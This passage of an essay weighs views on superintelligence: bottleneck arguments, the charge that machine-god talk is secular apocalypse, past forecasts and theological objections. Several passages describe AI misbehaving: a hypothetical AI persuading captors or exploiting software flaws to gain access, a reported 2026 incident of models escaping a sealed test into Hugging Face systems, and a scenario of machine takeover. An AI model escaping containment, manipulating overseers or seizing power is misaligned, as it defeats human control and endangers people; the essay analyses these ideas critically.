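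The formula only describes how long one result takes, though, not how many results can arrive together. If copies of the machine designed a thousand drugs at once, patients would still wait five years, but then they might get all of them. Amodei relies on this when he argues that many biological discoveries are independent, so researchers can pursue them in parallel. However, each drug would need its own trials, and hospitals and willing patients could run short.

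The slow share can also shrink. If better trial design halved the five years of waiting, the drug would take about two and a half years and the speed-up would double to four. The formula does not determine how much of the waiting is necessary.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on human institutions than on experiments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, with more and more jobs devoted to controlling it.

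Kapoor and Narayanan's argument depends on separating capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what it can bring about in the world. Power also depends on the system's tools, its access and people's reactions. A program that can move money has no power over an account it cannot reach. People's brains have changed little in ten thousand years, yet a person with an excavator can move more earth in a day than a prehistoric village could. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this distinction lets us reject the idea of a critical point in AI development after which people can no longer stay in control.

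The distinction is sound, but it does not show that a very capable system would stay weak. Such a system could use its capabilities to gain access, either by persuading somebody to grant it or by finding a flaw in the software that denies it. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner, for example, starts with no power and talks the captors into opening the door. Limits on access are still worth having, because the system has to overcome them and its owners have a chance to notice, but how well they work depends partly on how clever the system is.

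Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about the speed of ordinary adoption. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and the slower process in which people start using the products and organisations rearrange their work around them. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an early estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The resulting gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which is consistent with the tools saving about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used them. Use has grown since, but people typically try a new technology long before businesses reorganise around it. Factories, for example, had to reorganise before they got much benefit from electricity.

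Radiology is the favourite example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would clearly be better within five years. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. The case is good evidence that automating tasks need not eliminate a job, but the systems involved do little besides read scans. A system that could also talk to patients, consult the surgeon and take responsibility for mistakes would be a harder test of that claim.

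The slides also explain why Narayanan doubts that superintelligence would change this: "most tasks aren't like chess". People lose at chess because they cannot calculate enough, so a better calculator beats them easily. Writing may have an intrinsic limit, beyond which more intelligence would not make an essay noticeably better. In medical research, people are limited mostly by what nobody yet knows.

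In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) take a related view. They call it a scandal that Vinge's 1990s vision still shapes debate, and they deny that artificial general intelligence promises a bureaucracy that needs no people.

By late 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, and they want to take both seriously. They agree, for example, that clinical trials will delay new drugs whatever AI discovers, and then ask how to make the trials faster.

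They say many AI chief executives ignore bottlenecks, and link to Amodei's essay as an example. This is unfair, because Amodei spends much of his opening on bottlenecks. He and Kapoor agree that trials, data and institutions will slow things down, but they disagree about how long the delays will last, and neither has a measurement that settles it.

Some delays may also be worth keeping. In a note on AI research, Narayanan argues that people will keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and that this human bottleneck is essential for staying in control. He concedes that this arrangement could break down if AI systems improved themselves in a closed loop without people. A reformer can consistently want faster drug trials and slower self-improvement, but has to be able to tell which delays protect people and which only waste time.

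### Evidence from 2026

Software should be an easy case for AI, since programs need no cell cultures and cost almost nothing to copy. Many people expected software output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Narayanan reports that AI now more or less does so at many companies and teams, but that they still need human engineers and release software only moderately faster. He finds it unclear how much users have gained.

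Amdahl's law shows how a large speedup in coding could lead to a much smaller rise in software releases. Suppose that writing code takes up 30 per cent of the work on each release, and that AI makes it three times faster. Releases would rise by only a quarter. Even instant coding would raise them by only about 43 per cent, unless AI also sped up testing, decisions and the rest of the work. Users' limited time for new software may be another constraint.

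Science may not speed up even if each scientist works faster. Narayanan says individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, been slowing down. This paradox is not specific to AI, but he thinks AI makes it worse, because researchers who all use similar models end up with similar ideas.

He suspects it is too early to tell whether companies that rely on AI for research will suffer from this. It is hard to judge partly because researchers can immediately see how much more work they are getting done, but real progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

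AI research matters most, because an intelligence explosion would have to start there. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming behind Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), wrote that AI's programming work was already substantially speeding up the company's development of new models, and that within one or two years AI might build its next generation without people. He also described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI systems can do, and linked it to more computing power and training.

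Narayanan doubts that an intelligence explosion is close. Commenting on Anthropic's chart of how much of its work AI does, he warns against treating the automation of tasks as faster progress. The chart's highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at zero. He expects no sudden jump even if AI comes to do every task in most intellectual jobs.

The smooth increase that Amodei describes is not enough on its own to show how much AI contributed. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would slow down without extra help, and AI could be supplying just enough help to prevent that. But more computing power could have the same effect.

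Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks whose answers a computer can check and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. In the same year, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and no slow experiments are needed. This contrast supports the bottleneck view, but it also shows how fast AI can advance where the bottlenecks are missing.

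### Could a stronger machine get around them?

All this evidence comes from systems that still need a lot of human help. A stronger system might remove some of the obstacles that limit current ones. Amodei expects this to happen gradually. Such a system could develop laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, build the larger accelerator that physicists need, or improve how hospitals run trials. Over time, he writes, intelligence "increasingly routes around" the other factors, although physical laws still limit it.

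*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, further criticizes Amodei's essay for seeming to assume that for five to ten years the machines will be only slightly smarter than the best people, though much faster. The critic sees no reason for progress to stop there. Amodei says in a footnote that AI probably will build better AI, but that diminishing returns will make the effect smaller than one might imagine. That argument is reasonable for running a drug trial but less convincing for choosing which trial to run, where a much better mind might avoid ten failures before finding a success.

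Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine claims about direction with claims about speed and scale. Most of the evidence about bottlenecks concerns speed, and a delay is different from a permanent limit. A machine that needed fifty years to transform the world might end up just as powerful as one that did it sooner.

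A machine could also dominate people without overcoming the bottlenecks, because its human opponents face the same ones. If two armies march at the same speed, the one with a much better general is more likely to win. Bostrom's decisive lead is an advantage over rivals, so slow factories and experiments matter only if they slow the machine more than they slow everyone else. Some of these bottlenecks might do so, since people already own the factories.

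In his 2026 essay, Amodei imagines a country of 50 million geniuses that can take ten mental steps for each of ours, and thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. Its members would have no bodies, but they could use existing robots or hire people. He is much less doubtful about the strength of such a system than about the claim that it would inevitably want power, because training seems to give models a range of humanlike motives instead of one fixed goal.

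The 2026 essay also objects to "quasi-religious" ways of thinking about AI risk. Amodei had already complained in 2024 about company leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he now considers prophecies of doom unhelpful for the same reasons. But someone can reject religious language and still think the danger is large. On his account, a machine that cannot speed up a cell culture might still conquer the world.

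### What would decide the question

Better data could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could count code changes, software releases and downloads with each new generation of models. If coding activity doubled and releases barely rose, the bottlenecks would still be limiting output. If releases and downloads began to grow as fast as coding activity, AI would be overcoming those bottlenecks. Drug developers could track how long it takes to get from choosing a target to finishing the last trial, separately from how many drugs they start. They could also compare the results of computer-simulated trials with the results in patients.

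The most useful figures for judging self-improvement would be the rate of progress with computing power and staff held fixed, and the share of work that needs a person. Even if that share fell to 1 per cent, people might still be the slowest part of the process, so an outsider would also need to know how long their work takes.

None of those figures would measure relative advantage. To measure it, researchers could set teams with a stronger model against teams with a weaker one in negotiations, war games and attacks on test networks, giving both sides the same tools and the same delays. Repeating the contests with wider gaps between the models would show whether the advantage levels off. Most struggles for power probably lie somewhere between chess, where the stronger player's share of wins rises with the gap in skill until the weaker player has almost no chance, and coin tossing, where each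 player wins half the time however clever they are.

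## The view that talk of machine gods is religion in secular form

Amodei complains that some of his fellow executives talk like prophets. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks the resemblance goes much deeper than tone. On his account, Moravec and Kurzweil retold the story found in ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, with technology in the role of God. Other critics are more concerned with who benefits from the language now than with where it came from. Some in both groups also doubt that such machines are coming, which is a separate question.

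### Apocalypse without God

An apocalypse was originally a kind of text in which God reveals how history will end. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds three main elements in the early Jewish and Christian examples: the writers feel alienated from the present world, want a heavenly new one, and expect people to receive purified bodies to live in there. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) matches 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation with passages from modern books on robots.

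In the ancient texts, good people suffer because evil powers rule the world. In the writing of Moravec and Kurzweil, the body plays that role, because it makes people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" is the worst aspect of a person's death.

The ancient authors were also sure that rescue would come soon, because God had already decided the outcome. Kurzweil relies instead on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which extends the steady improvement of computer chips to orderly systems in general, including human culture. De Garis suggested that the laws of physics might make supremely intelligent machines inevitable.

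The new world comes next, as Moravec's robots spread through space and leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". Geraci also sees a similarity in the order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem arrives. In Moravec's *Robot*, people first enjoy a "comfortable tribalism" while machines do the work, and later leave biology behind.

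Paul told the Corinthians that the dead would rise in bodies that could not decay. Kurzweil wrote that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". He and Moravec also expect to bring back the dead as simulations. Both think a person is a pattern in the brain and that a good enough copy would therefore be the same person.

The modern stories match ancient apocalypses well in plot but not in moral. The ancient ones are largely about justice, with God punishing the persecutors and rewarding the faithful. Moravec's robots judge nobody, and a murderer could upload his mind as easily as anyone else. The modern authors also disagree with one another. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

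Some of this writing is openly religious. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote that the world needs a new religion. But these are popular books, and ordinary robotics research doesn't depend on them. When Geraci visited Moravec's old institute at Carnegie Mellon, many people there told him they had never discussed such claims.

Geraci uses Japan to show that the story depends on its religious surroundings. Followers of Shinto, the country's indigenous religion, see sacred power in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers. When factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rites to welcome them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood, although he said no one could be sure a robot would ever be conscious. These beliefs don't require the world to end. Geraci admits that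 one country is a small sample, but the example suggests that people can build the same robots without expecting salvation from them.

### Who gains from the story

Geraci thought that themes of salvation gave these books cultural authority. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), the literary scholar James O'Sullivan asks who uses that authority now. He argues that talk of a coming superintelligence moves attention from what companies do today to what machines might do later. Software already directs warehouse workers' movements and times their breaks, and moderators look at violent images all day to train filters. Both groups get little attention compared with the possible end of humanity.

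The story also makes the builders look indispensable. If a godlike machine is inevitable, the public needs responsible people to build it first, and they will need a lot of money and few restrictions. O'Sullivan thinks this helps to explain how companies without steady profits reach enormous valuations. Ordinary accounts seem hardly relevant to a firm that is building the last invention humanity will ever need, so Good's old phrase now helps to raise money. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) makes a similar complaint about SpaceX's June 2026 share sale. It describes the promised machines as "omniscient and omnipotent", which goes far beyond the usual definitions.

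The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, explains that warning that a technology could wipe out civilisation can help sell it, because the warning implies that the technology is very powerful. He does not think the people who give these warnings are lying. He accepts that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off alarm in September 2026, was truly worried. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blames a press and a political class that let the industry set the terms of the debate.

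Ball's best example is the language used to describe a break-in in July 2026, when OpenAI models got out of a sealed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. News reports described a model that had "gone rogue", and the investigators OpenAI commissioned wrote of "coordinators" and "recruiters" among the software agents. In these descriptions, the software is the culprit and the engineers hardly appear. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the company had turned off its usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

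O'Sullivan thinks AI companies drop their talk of saving humanity as soon as it threatens profit. The philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement that Torres now attacks, gives nearly the opposite account of their motive. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) argues that people founded the companies to bring about a utopia of posthuman minds across the universe, and that profit became a significant motive only after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, a movement that uses reason and evidence to try to do as much good as possible.

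His main case is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and employees threatened to leave. Altman soon returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. This is good evidence that financial interests prevailed. But the directors who dismissed him were plainly not trying to raise the company's value, so somebody near the top must have taken other considerations seriously.

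Commercial interest can explain why the story spread so far and why some executives repeat it so often, but it isn't the only reason people believe it. Coxon gave up a job over the belief. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the whole industry, which someone trying to sell AI would be unlikely to want. The story is also older than the AI companies, and neither Good in 1965 nor Moravec in 1978 had one to promote.

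Torres also thinks the danger is real. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres accuses Altman of a "messianic mission" and calls for boycotts and protests to stop the race. These views are consistent, because a builder might be driven by faith and still build something that kills people.

Ten years earlier, in an essay for Aeon, the philosopher Luciano Floridi had attacked both a church of "Singularitarians" and an opposing camp of "AItheists", who were just as certain that no computer could ever think. Floridi considered truly intelligent machines logically possible but utterly implausible, and wanted people to worry about what mindless machines were already doing. That advice has held up better than his confidence about what was implausible, because systems he might still call mindless have since solved problems that generations of mathematicians had failed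 to solve.

### From "religious" to "false"

Geraci left open in 2010 whether the predictions were accurate, but says in *Engineering Prophecies* that the parallels "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines", since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. The strength of this argument depends on which other forecasts we compare these predictions with. Predictions of the end of the world have failed many times, while many predictions that machines would take over some human skill, such as weaving, arithmetic or chess, have come true. A resemblance to Revelation doesn't establish which group is the right comparison.

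Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked this kind of theory partly because it resembled Genesis. The resemblance was real, but in the 1960s radio astronomers detected radiation left over from the early universe, and most of their colleagues accepted that the universe had begun in a hot, dense state.

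The origin of a belief can still matter. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to be right, but nobody should consult it, because it would show 20 degrees in a blizzard. In the same way, a resemblance to religion counts against a belief if it shows that people would hold the belief whether or not it were true. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, and a standard rule of probability shows how much it can do:

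odds after hearing the believers = odds before × P(they believe it, if true) / P(they believe it, if false)

Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that superintelligence will arrive this century. You then learn that many engineers expect it. If they would be twice as likely to expect it if it were coming as if it were not, your odds become 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. If their culture would have made them equally likely to expect it in either case, your estimate stays at 10 per cent.

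So even a complete debunking only returns you to the 10 per cent probability you held before hearing from the believers, and gives no reason to go lower. It also doesn't affect any evidence you can check without trusting them, such as the price of computation or a program's score on a test.

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Thomas Moynihan compares this debate with an older one about the idea of progress. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was only the Christian expectation of the end of history in disguise, so its defenders had no right to call it rational. Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that people had developed the idea for themselves, as their discoveries accumulated and the apocalypse repeatedly failed to arrive. But Christianity, he argued, had also taught Europeans to expect answers to questions such as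 what history is for, and people stretched a reasonable idea about improving tools and knowledge until it seemed to answer those questions too.

Moynihan thinks something similar may be happening with AI, and finds echoes of theology in both fears and hopes about it. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished what God has chosen to do from everything God's absolute power could do, and some found the second frightening. Moynihan compares this distinction to the one between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. He denies that such echoes make the risk unreal, and recommends extra care wherever people expect an aligned machine to settle every question and bring history to a perfect end.

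That seems the right place to be suspicious, because a machine might cure diseases without there being any final answer for it to find about how people should live. Moynihan also points out that extinction is a very different idea from apocalypse. Revelation ends with the triumph of good, whereas after extinction the universe carries on with nobody in it to care about good or evil. People seeking comfort would therefore be unlikely to choose a belief in extinction.

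People accused of running a cult have answered in several ways. Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that he had not been looking for a substitute for religion but had begun studying technology trends to time his inventions. This is the right kind of reply to a debunking argument because it offers a different cause for the belief, though people are not always reliable about their own motives. Yudkowsky granted more, arguing in 2007 that any group with an unusual goal, good or bad, tends to become cultish unless its members keep resisting that tendency.

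Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies to Torres that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, and that if a community doing so counts as a religion, there is nothing sinister about religion. Brennan also objects to treating seven ideas as one creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and some of them spend their money on malaria nets. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, since people who think AI might kill everyone within thirty years give it priority, while people who don't think so worry more about climate change. This is largely right about priorities, but it doesn't quite answer the debunking argument, which is about why one group came to believe that AI might kill everyone so soon.

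### The record of dated forecasts

A belief that responds to evidence should produce more accurate dated predictions than a prophecy does. Several people in this debate have made such predictions. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* collects Yudkowsky's early ones, and the rest come from the forecasters' own writings.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
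|---|---|---|
| Good, around 1960 | An ultraintelligent machine in 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | More probable than not before 2000 | Did not happen |
| Moravec, 1978 | Hardware equal to a human brain in ten years | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | The singularity in 2021, later changed to 2025 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap hardware equal to a human brain in the 2020s | Roughly right |
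| Yudkowsky, early 2000s | His own institute builds a superintelligence around 2008 or 2010 | Missed |

Yudkowsky also expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, to destroy humanity by 2010. In every miss in the table, the forecaster expected too much too soon, sometimes by a wide margin. By Moravec's own figures, a leading supercomputer was still thousands of times less powerful than a brain three years after his first deadline.

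These failures are a good reason to distrust the next predicted date. They are weaker evidence about whether the event will ever happen, because someone can predict a real event too early. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, concludes that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right" after comparing Yudkowsky's record with other failed predictions of disaster, such as Malthus's.

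Moravec reached his successful 1998 forecast by redoing his retina-based estimate of the brain's power, which this time came to about 100 trillion instructions a second, and then extending the falling price of computation until a machine of that speed became cheap. A graphics card that cost about $2,000 in 2025 can do roughly that many arithmetic operations a second. Unlike a prophecy, the forecast depended on what happened in the world, and it would have failed if computers had stopped getting cheaper in 2000.

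But he was forecasting hardware, and he expected ability to follow soon after. It has followed unevenly, and machines in 2026 are much better at mathematics and programming than at housework. Good's forecast has not come true by his definition, a quarter of a century after his deadline.

O'Sullivan has a different complaint about the dates, which is that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. He says the predicted date keeps moving later, always near enough to attract investment but too far away for anyone to be held to account. The 95 such forecasts that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected in 2012 partly support him, since more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala also checked whether forecasters tend to choose dates within their own lifetimes, as people hoping to escape death might,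 and found no evidence that they do.

The predicted date has lately stopped moving back. Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that AI would be smarter than all of humanity together within five years, as Maréchal reports. On 25 July Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) reject the claim in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. Musk and Altman run companies that benefit from the excitement, so their dates deserve some scepticism. A critic's change of mind is more informative. In *The Singularity Cult*, the science journalist John Horgan recalls treating the idea as a joke 17 years earlier and says he now takes it seriously. His two reasons are that ChatGPT surprised him and that the billionaires who believe in the idea have political power. The second is a reason to take the believers seriously whether or not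 they are right.

The forecasts about clever machines have begun to come true, but there has been far less progress toward the promises that most resemble Paul's. Nobody has moved a human mind into a computer or brought back a dead person as a simulation. In 2024 neuroscientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is still far from a working mind. Geraci's suspicion is much stronger here, because there is little evidence for these promises beyond the confidence of people who very much want them to be true.

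## The view that nothing built can be God

Geraci and the other critics mostly ask whether the predictions about machines are true and who gains from them. Many Jewish, Christian and Muslim thinkers have an objection that would stand even if every prediction came true. In classical theism, God has no maker, could not have failed to exist, and gives everything else its existence. A machine has a maker, so on this view no increase in intelligence would bring it closer to being God.

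### A difference in kind

Avicenna, a Muslim philosopher who worked in Persia in the early eleventh century, gave the most influential argument for this difference. He divided things into the contingent, which could have failed to exist, and the necessary, which could not have. A contingent thing needs a cause to explain why it exists. Its cause may be contingent too, and so on, perhaps without end. But Avicenna argued that all the contingent things taken together could also have failed to exist, so the whole collection needs a cause outside it. That cause must be necessary, because a contingent one would be part of the collection. He identified this necessary cause with God.

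An ultraintelligent machine would plainly be among the things that depend on something else to exist. It would exist only because engineers chose to design it and someone chose to pay for its electricity. Making it more intelligent would not change this, just as Arthur Conan Doyle could have made Sherlock Holmes twice as clever without bringing him any closer to being the author.

In the twelfth century, the Jewish philosopher Maimonides argued in *The Guide for the Perplexed* that God's knowledge and ours have nothing in common except the word. If so, a machine could know a great deal and still have none of the kind of knowledge God has. Aquinas thought this too strict, because people who call God wise would then be saying nothing about him. He held that such words apply to God by analogy, and that a creature's wisdom is a limited likeness of God's. On his view, a very wise machine would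 resemble God as a very wise person does, but no amount of extra wisdom would make it God.

Philosophers have disputed Avicenna's argument for centuries. David Hume doubted that anything exists necessarily, because whatever we can imagine existing, we can also imagine not existing. He also thought that once we have explained each member of a collection, there may be nothing left to explain about the whole. These are reasons to doubt that God exists, but someone who accepts them can still agree that a machine, being built, could not be God.

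### The attributes, one at a time

In *ASI as the New God*, Uyar (2024) matches the attributes of God with the abilities of an artificial superintelligence (ASI). He predicts that people will come to see the machine as a deity and obey it, though he does not claim that it would be one. He calls this form of government "technocratic theocracy".

His argument is strongest on knowledge. A machine with access to the whole internet, and to data from household appliances and industrial sensors, would know far more than any person. More intelligence would let it infer more from the same data, which would bring it closer to knowing everything, though still far from it. But it would still have to learn about things by observing them, whereas Aquinas held that God knows things as a craftsman knows a table, because he made it.

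Uyar's example of power is a one-dollar calculator. Nobody checks its answer when it multiplies two five-digit numbers, so he calls it omnipotent within its narrow range and expects an ASI to have the same standing in every field. But this example shows reliability rather than power, since a calculator that is never wrong still can't pick up a pencil. Greater intelligence probably would give a machine more power, within the limits that Kelly and Amodei discuss, but the machine would still have to work under the laws of physics, which an all-powerful God made. Uyar accepts this, calling unlimited power "a trait it cannot possess" and noting that the machine could not create matter.

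Uyar concedes even more about goodness, since he thinks an ASI would not inherently have moral authority, but he worries that people would grant it that authority anyway. He imagines a machine that has ended a third world war and prevented a dozen others, and then announces "100 names to kill tomorrow" for the good of future generations. Believers have often accepted disasters as part of God's plan, and he expects many people to reason about the machine the same way. But believers who trust God through a disaster do so because they think God is perfectly good, whereas people would have only the machine's good record to go on. If the orthogonality thesis is right, its intelligence would be no further evidence that its goals are good.

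Presence everywhere has little to do with intelligence. Uyar notes that 5.35 billion people, about 66 per cent of the world, used the internet in January 2024, and argues that the machine's omnipresence will be physically complete once everyone does. A weather app could become omnipresent in the same way. He adds that with biometric sensors a machine might be closer to a person than the jugular vein, as the Qur'an says of God. For Aquinas, however, God is present in all things, including those with no sensors or signal, because he keeps them in existence.

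Uyar leaves out the next five attributes, and a machine does worst on these. A clever machine might last a very long time, since it would be good at avoiding accidents and keeping copies of itself, but it would still have had a beginning. For writers who place God outside time, even a machine that never ended would be no closer to God, because computing is a series of steps in time. A machine also could not become uncreated, because somebody would still have built it even if it later replaced every chip and rewrote all its code.

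Greater intelligence tends to make a machine less like God in simplicity, changelessness and impassibility. Developers have often made their models more capable by giving them more parts, and a machine that learns changes with everything it learns. A machine can know about the world only if something in the world acts on it. Theists such as Hartshorne drop some of these attributes, which makes their God a little more like a machine, but hardly any theist would accept a God whom somebody had built.

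### Idolatry

These comparisons cannot refute Uyar's main prediction, because people may treat a machine as a god whatever its attributes. Jewish, Christian and Muslim writers call this idolatry, which means giving a made thing the trust or worship due to God alone. They regard it as a serious wrong as well as a mistake.

Isaiah 44 mocks the worship of man-made objects, and an article from The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, applies the passage to AI. A carpenter carves a piece of wood into the figure of a man. He burns part of the same tree to warm himself and bake his bread, and he prays to the figure. In a modern version, a company could use half of a data centre to sort invoices and the other half to seek the meaning of life.

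*Antiqua et nova* (2025), which two Vatican departments issued with Pope Francis's approval, states the objection most carefully. It begins from the commandment against idols and declares that "the presumption of substituting God for an artifact of human making is idolatry". It argues that AI could be more tempting than older idols because the idols mocked in the Psalms have mouths but do not speak, whereas AI can speak, or at least seem to. Because people made AI and trained it on human writing, it concludes that "it is not AI that is ultimately deified and worshipped, but humanity itself", which becomes enslaved to its own work.

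The last step fits a chatbot that repeats what people have written, but it fits less well with a machine that had gone far beyond its training and held views no person ever had. The Vatican also quotes the Book of Wisdom, where the maker of an idol is better than the idol because he is alive and the idol never was. That argument would be weaker if a machine turned out to be conscious, but the objection to worship doesn't depend on it. Children are alive and may grow up to be far cleverer than the parents who made them, but their parents still should not worship them.

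Pope Leo XIV has focused on the claim that machines lack an inner life. In May 2026 he published the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, a letter on AI to the whole Catholic Church. On 30 October Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, quoted from it to an audience of AI scientists. In the passage he quoted, he says that AI systems do not have experiences or bodies, do not feel joy or pain, and do not know from the inside what love, work, friendship and responsibility mean. "Machines are tools, not persons", he told the scientists, according to the English version in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. The God of the Bible is personal, so if Leo is right, a machine lacks something that every believer shares with God.

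Leo's reason for rejecting legal personhood for machines resembles the complaint about idols. He warned that such status could hide the people responsible and leave those harmed facing "a faceless entity". He also said that the future of AI is "not pre-determined", and that people have a duty to refuse some uses of it. Something that people can decide not to build is contingent in Avicenna's sense, so it cannot be a necessary being.

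The encyclical did not impress some of the people Leo is worried about. Creative Good, a newsletter that sums up the encyclical as a warning against making AI an idol, relays interviews that the reporter Cade Metz did at A.G.I. House, a $68 million mansion where enthusiasts hold meetings and hackathons. One of the house's founders compared AI to the Second Coming and wondered whether the Vatican might use it to "create a New Jerusalem".

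Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian who also trained as a computer scientist, explains why people might seek the company of a greater mind in a machine. In *The Artifice of Intelligence* (2023) she follows the Protestant theologian Karl Barth, who thought that people resemble God through their relationships more than through their reason. Barth had four tests of a real relationship: two people look each other in the eye, speak and listen to each other, help each other, and do all this gladly. A machine might speak and help, but Herzfeld doubts that anything without a body or feelings could do so gladly. On this account, people who turn to a machine for such company want something real but won't find it there. Christianity Today (2025) similarly argues that people crave certainty from AI, just as the Israelites did from the golden calf.

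The philosopher Jacob Howland (2023), who has written about Plato and the Talmud, reads the story of the calf differently. He thinks idolatry "springs from the will to mastery", so the calf had to be silent. Unlike the God of Sinai, a calf that couldn't talk would give the Israelites no commandments and let them do as they liked. He thinks today's idols do talk back, but only through ventriloquism, in a borrowed human voice. This is a good description of a chatbot that flatters its user. It also suggests that a superintelligence nobody could control would make a poor idol, since people couldn't use it to get their own way. They might still be tempted to submit to it, but that is the opposite of wanting mastery.

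Maimonides explains how that submission might come about. In his code of Jewish law, he wrote that idolatry began with plausible reasoning. God had given the stars a place of honour, people thought, so he must want them to honour the stars too, as a king wants his subjects to respect his ministers. Over generations, they forgot God. Uyar's machine gains authority just as gradually. People trust it because it has been right, officials give it harder decisions, and eventually nobody checks those decisions.

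The Qur'an also tells the story of the calf, but there the calf lows, and the people's mistake is failing to notice that it could neither answer nor guide them. A good AI system does both, so to explain why worshipping it would still be wrong, a Muslim could turn to al-Ghazali, who died in 1111. He imagined a condemned man whose king sends a written pardon, and who then thanks the ink, the paper and the pen. The pen did write the pardon, but only because the king moved it, and al-Ghazali thought that everything in the world depends on God in this way. A patient whose life was saved by a machine's new drug could reasonably be glad of the machine, but on al-Ghazali's account the machine would depend on God as the pen depended on the king.

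An atheist will not accept that any trust belongs to God alone, but can use much of this argument. People rely on doctors without worshipping them, because they can ask for a second opinion and change doctors. Believers trust God without such conditions. If people responded to Uyar's list of a hundred names by saying that the machine must know something, they would be trusting a product unconditionally, which would be a bad idea whether or not God exists.

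### Would we know the difference?

The science writer Michael Shermer has proposed a law that challenges theists: "any sufficiently advanced extraterrestrial intelligence is indistinguishable from God". The law, from a 2002 column for *Scientific American*, adapts Arthur C. Clarke's statement that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Shermer argued that technology develops far faster than bodies evolve and that civilisations could have started millions of years apart, so we are very unlikely to meet one that is only slightly ahead of us. Any aliens we meet will probably be so far ahead that they could engineer life, and perhaps planets and stars, and people have usually regarded such abilities as the mark of a god.

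Whether an alien is "indistinguishable" from God depends on the observer as well as the alien. In 1504 Christopher Columbus, stranded in Jamaica, warned the islanders that his God was angry with them for withholding food and would darken the moon. He had an almanac that predicted an eclipse. The islanders brought him food after the moon darkened, but anyone with the same almanac could have recognized the trick.

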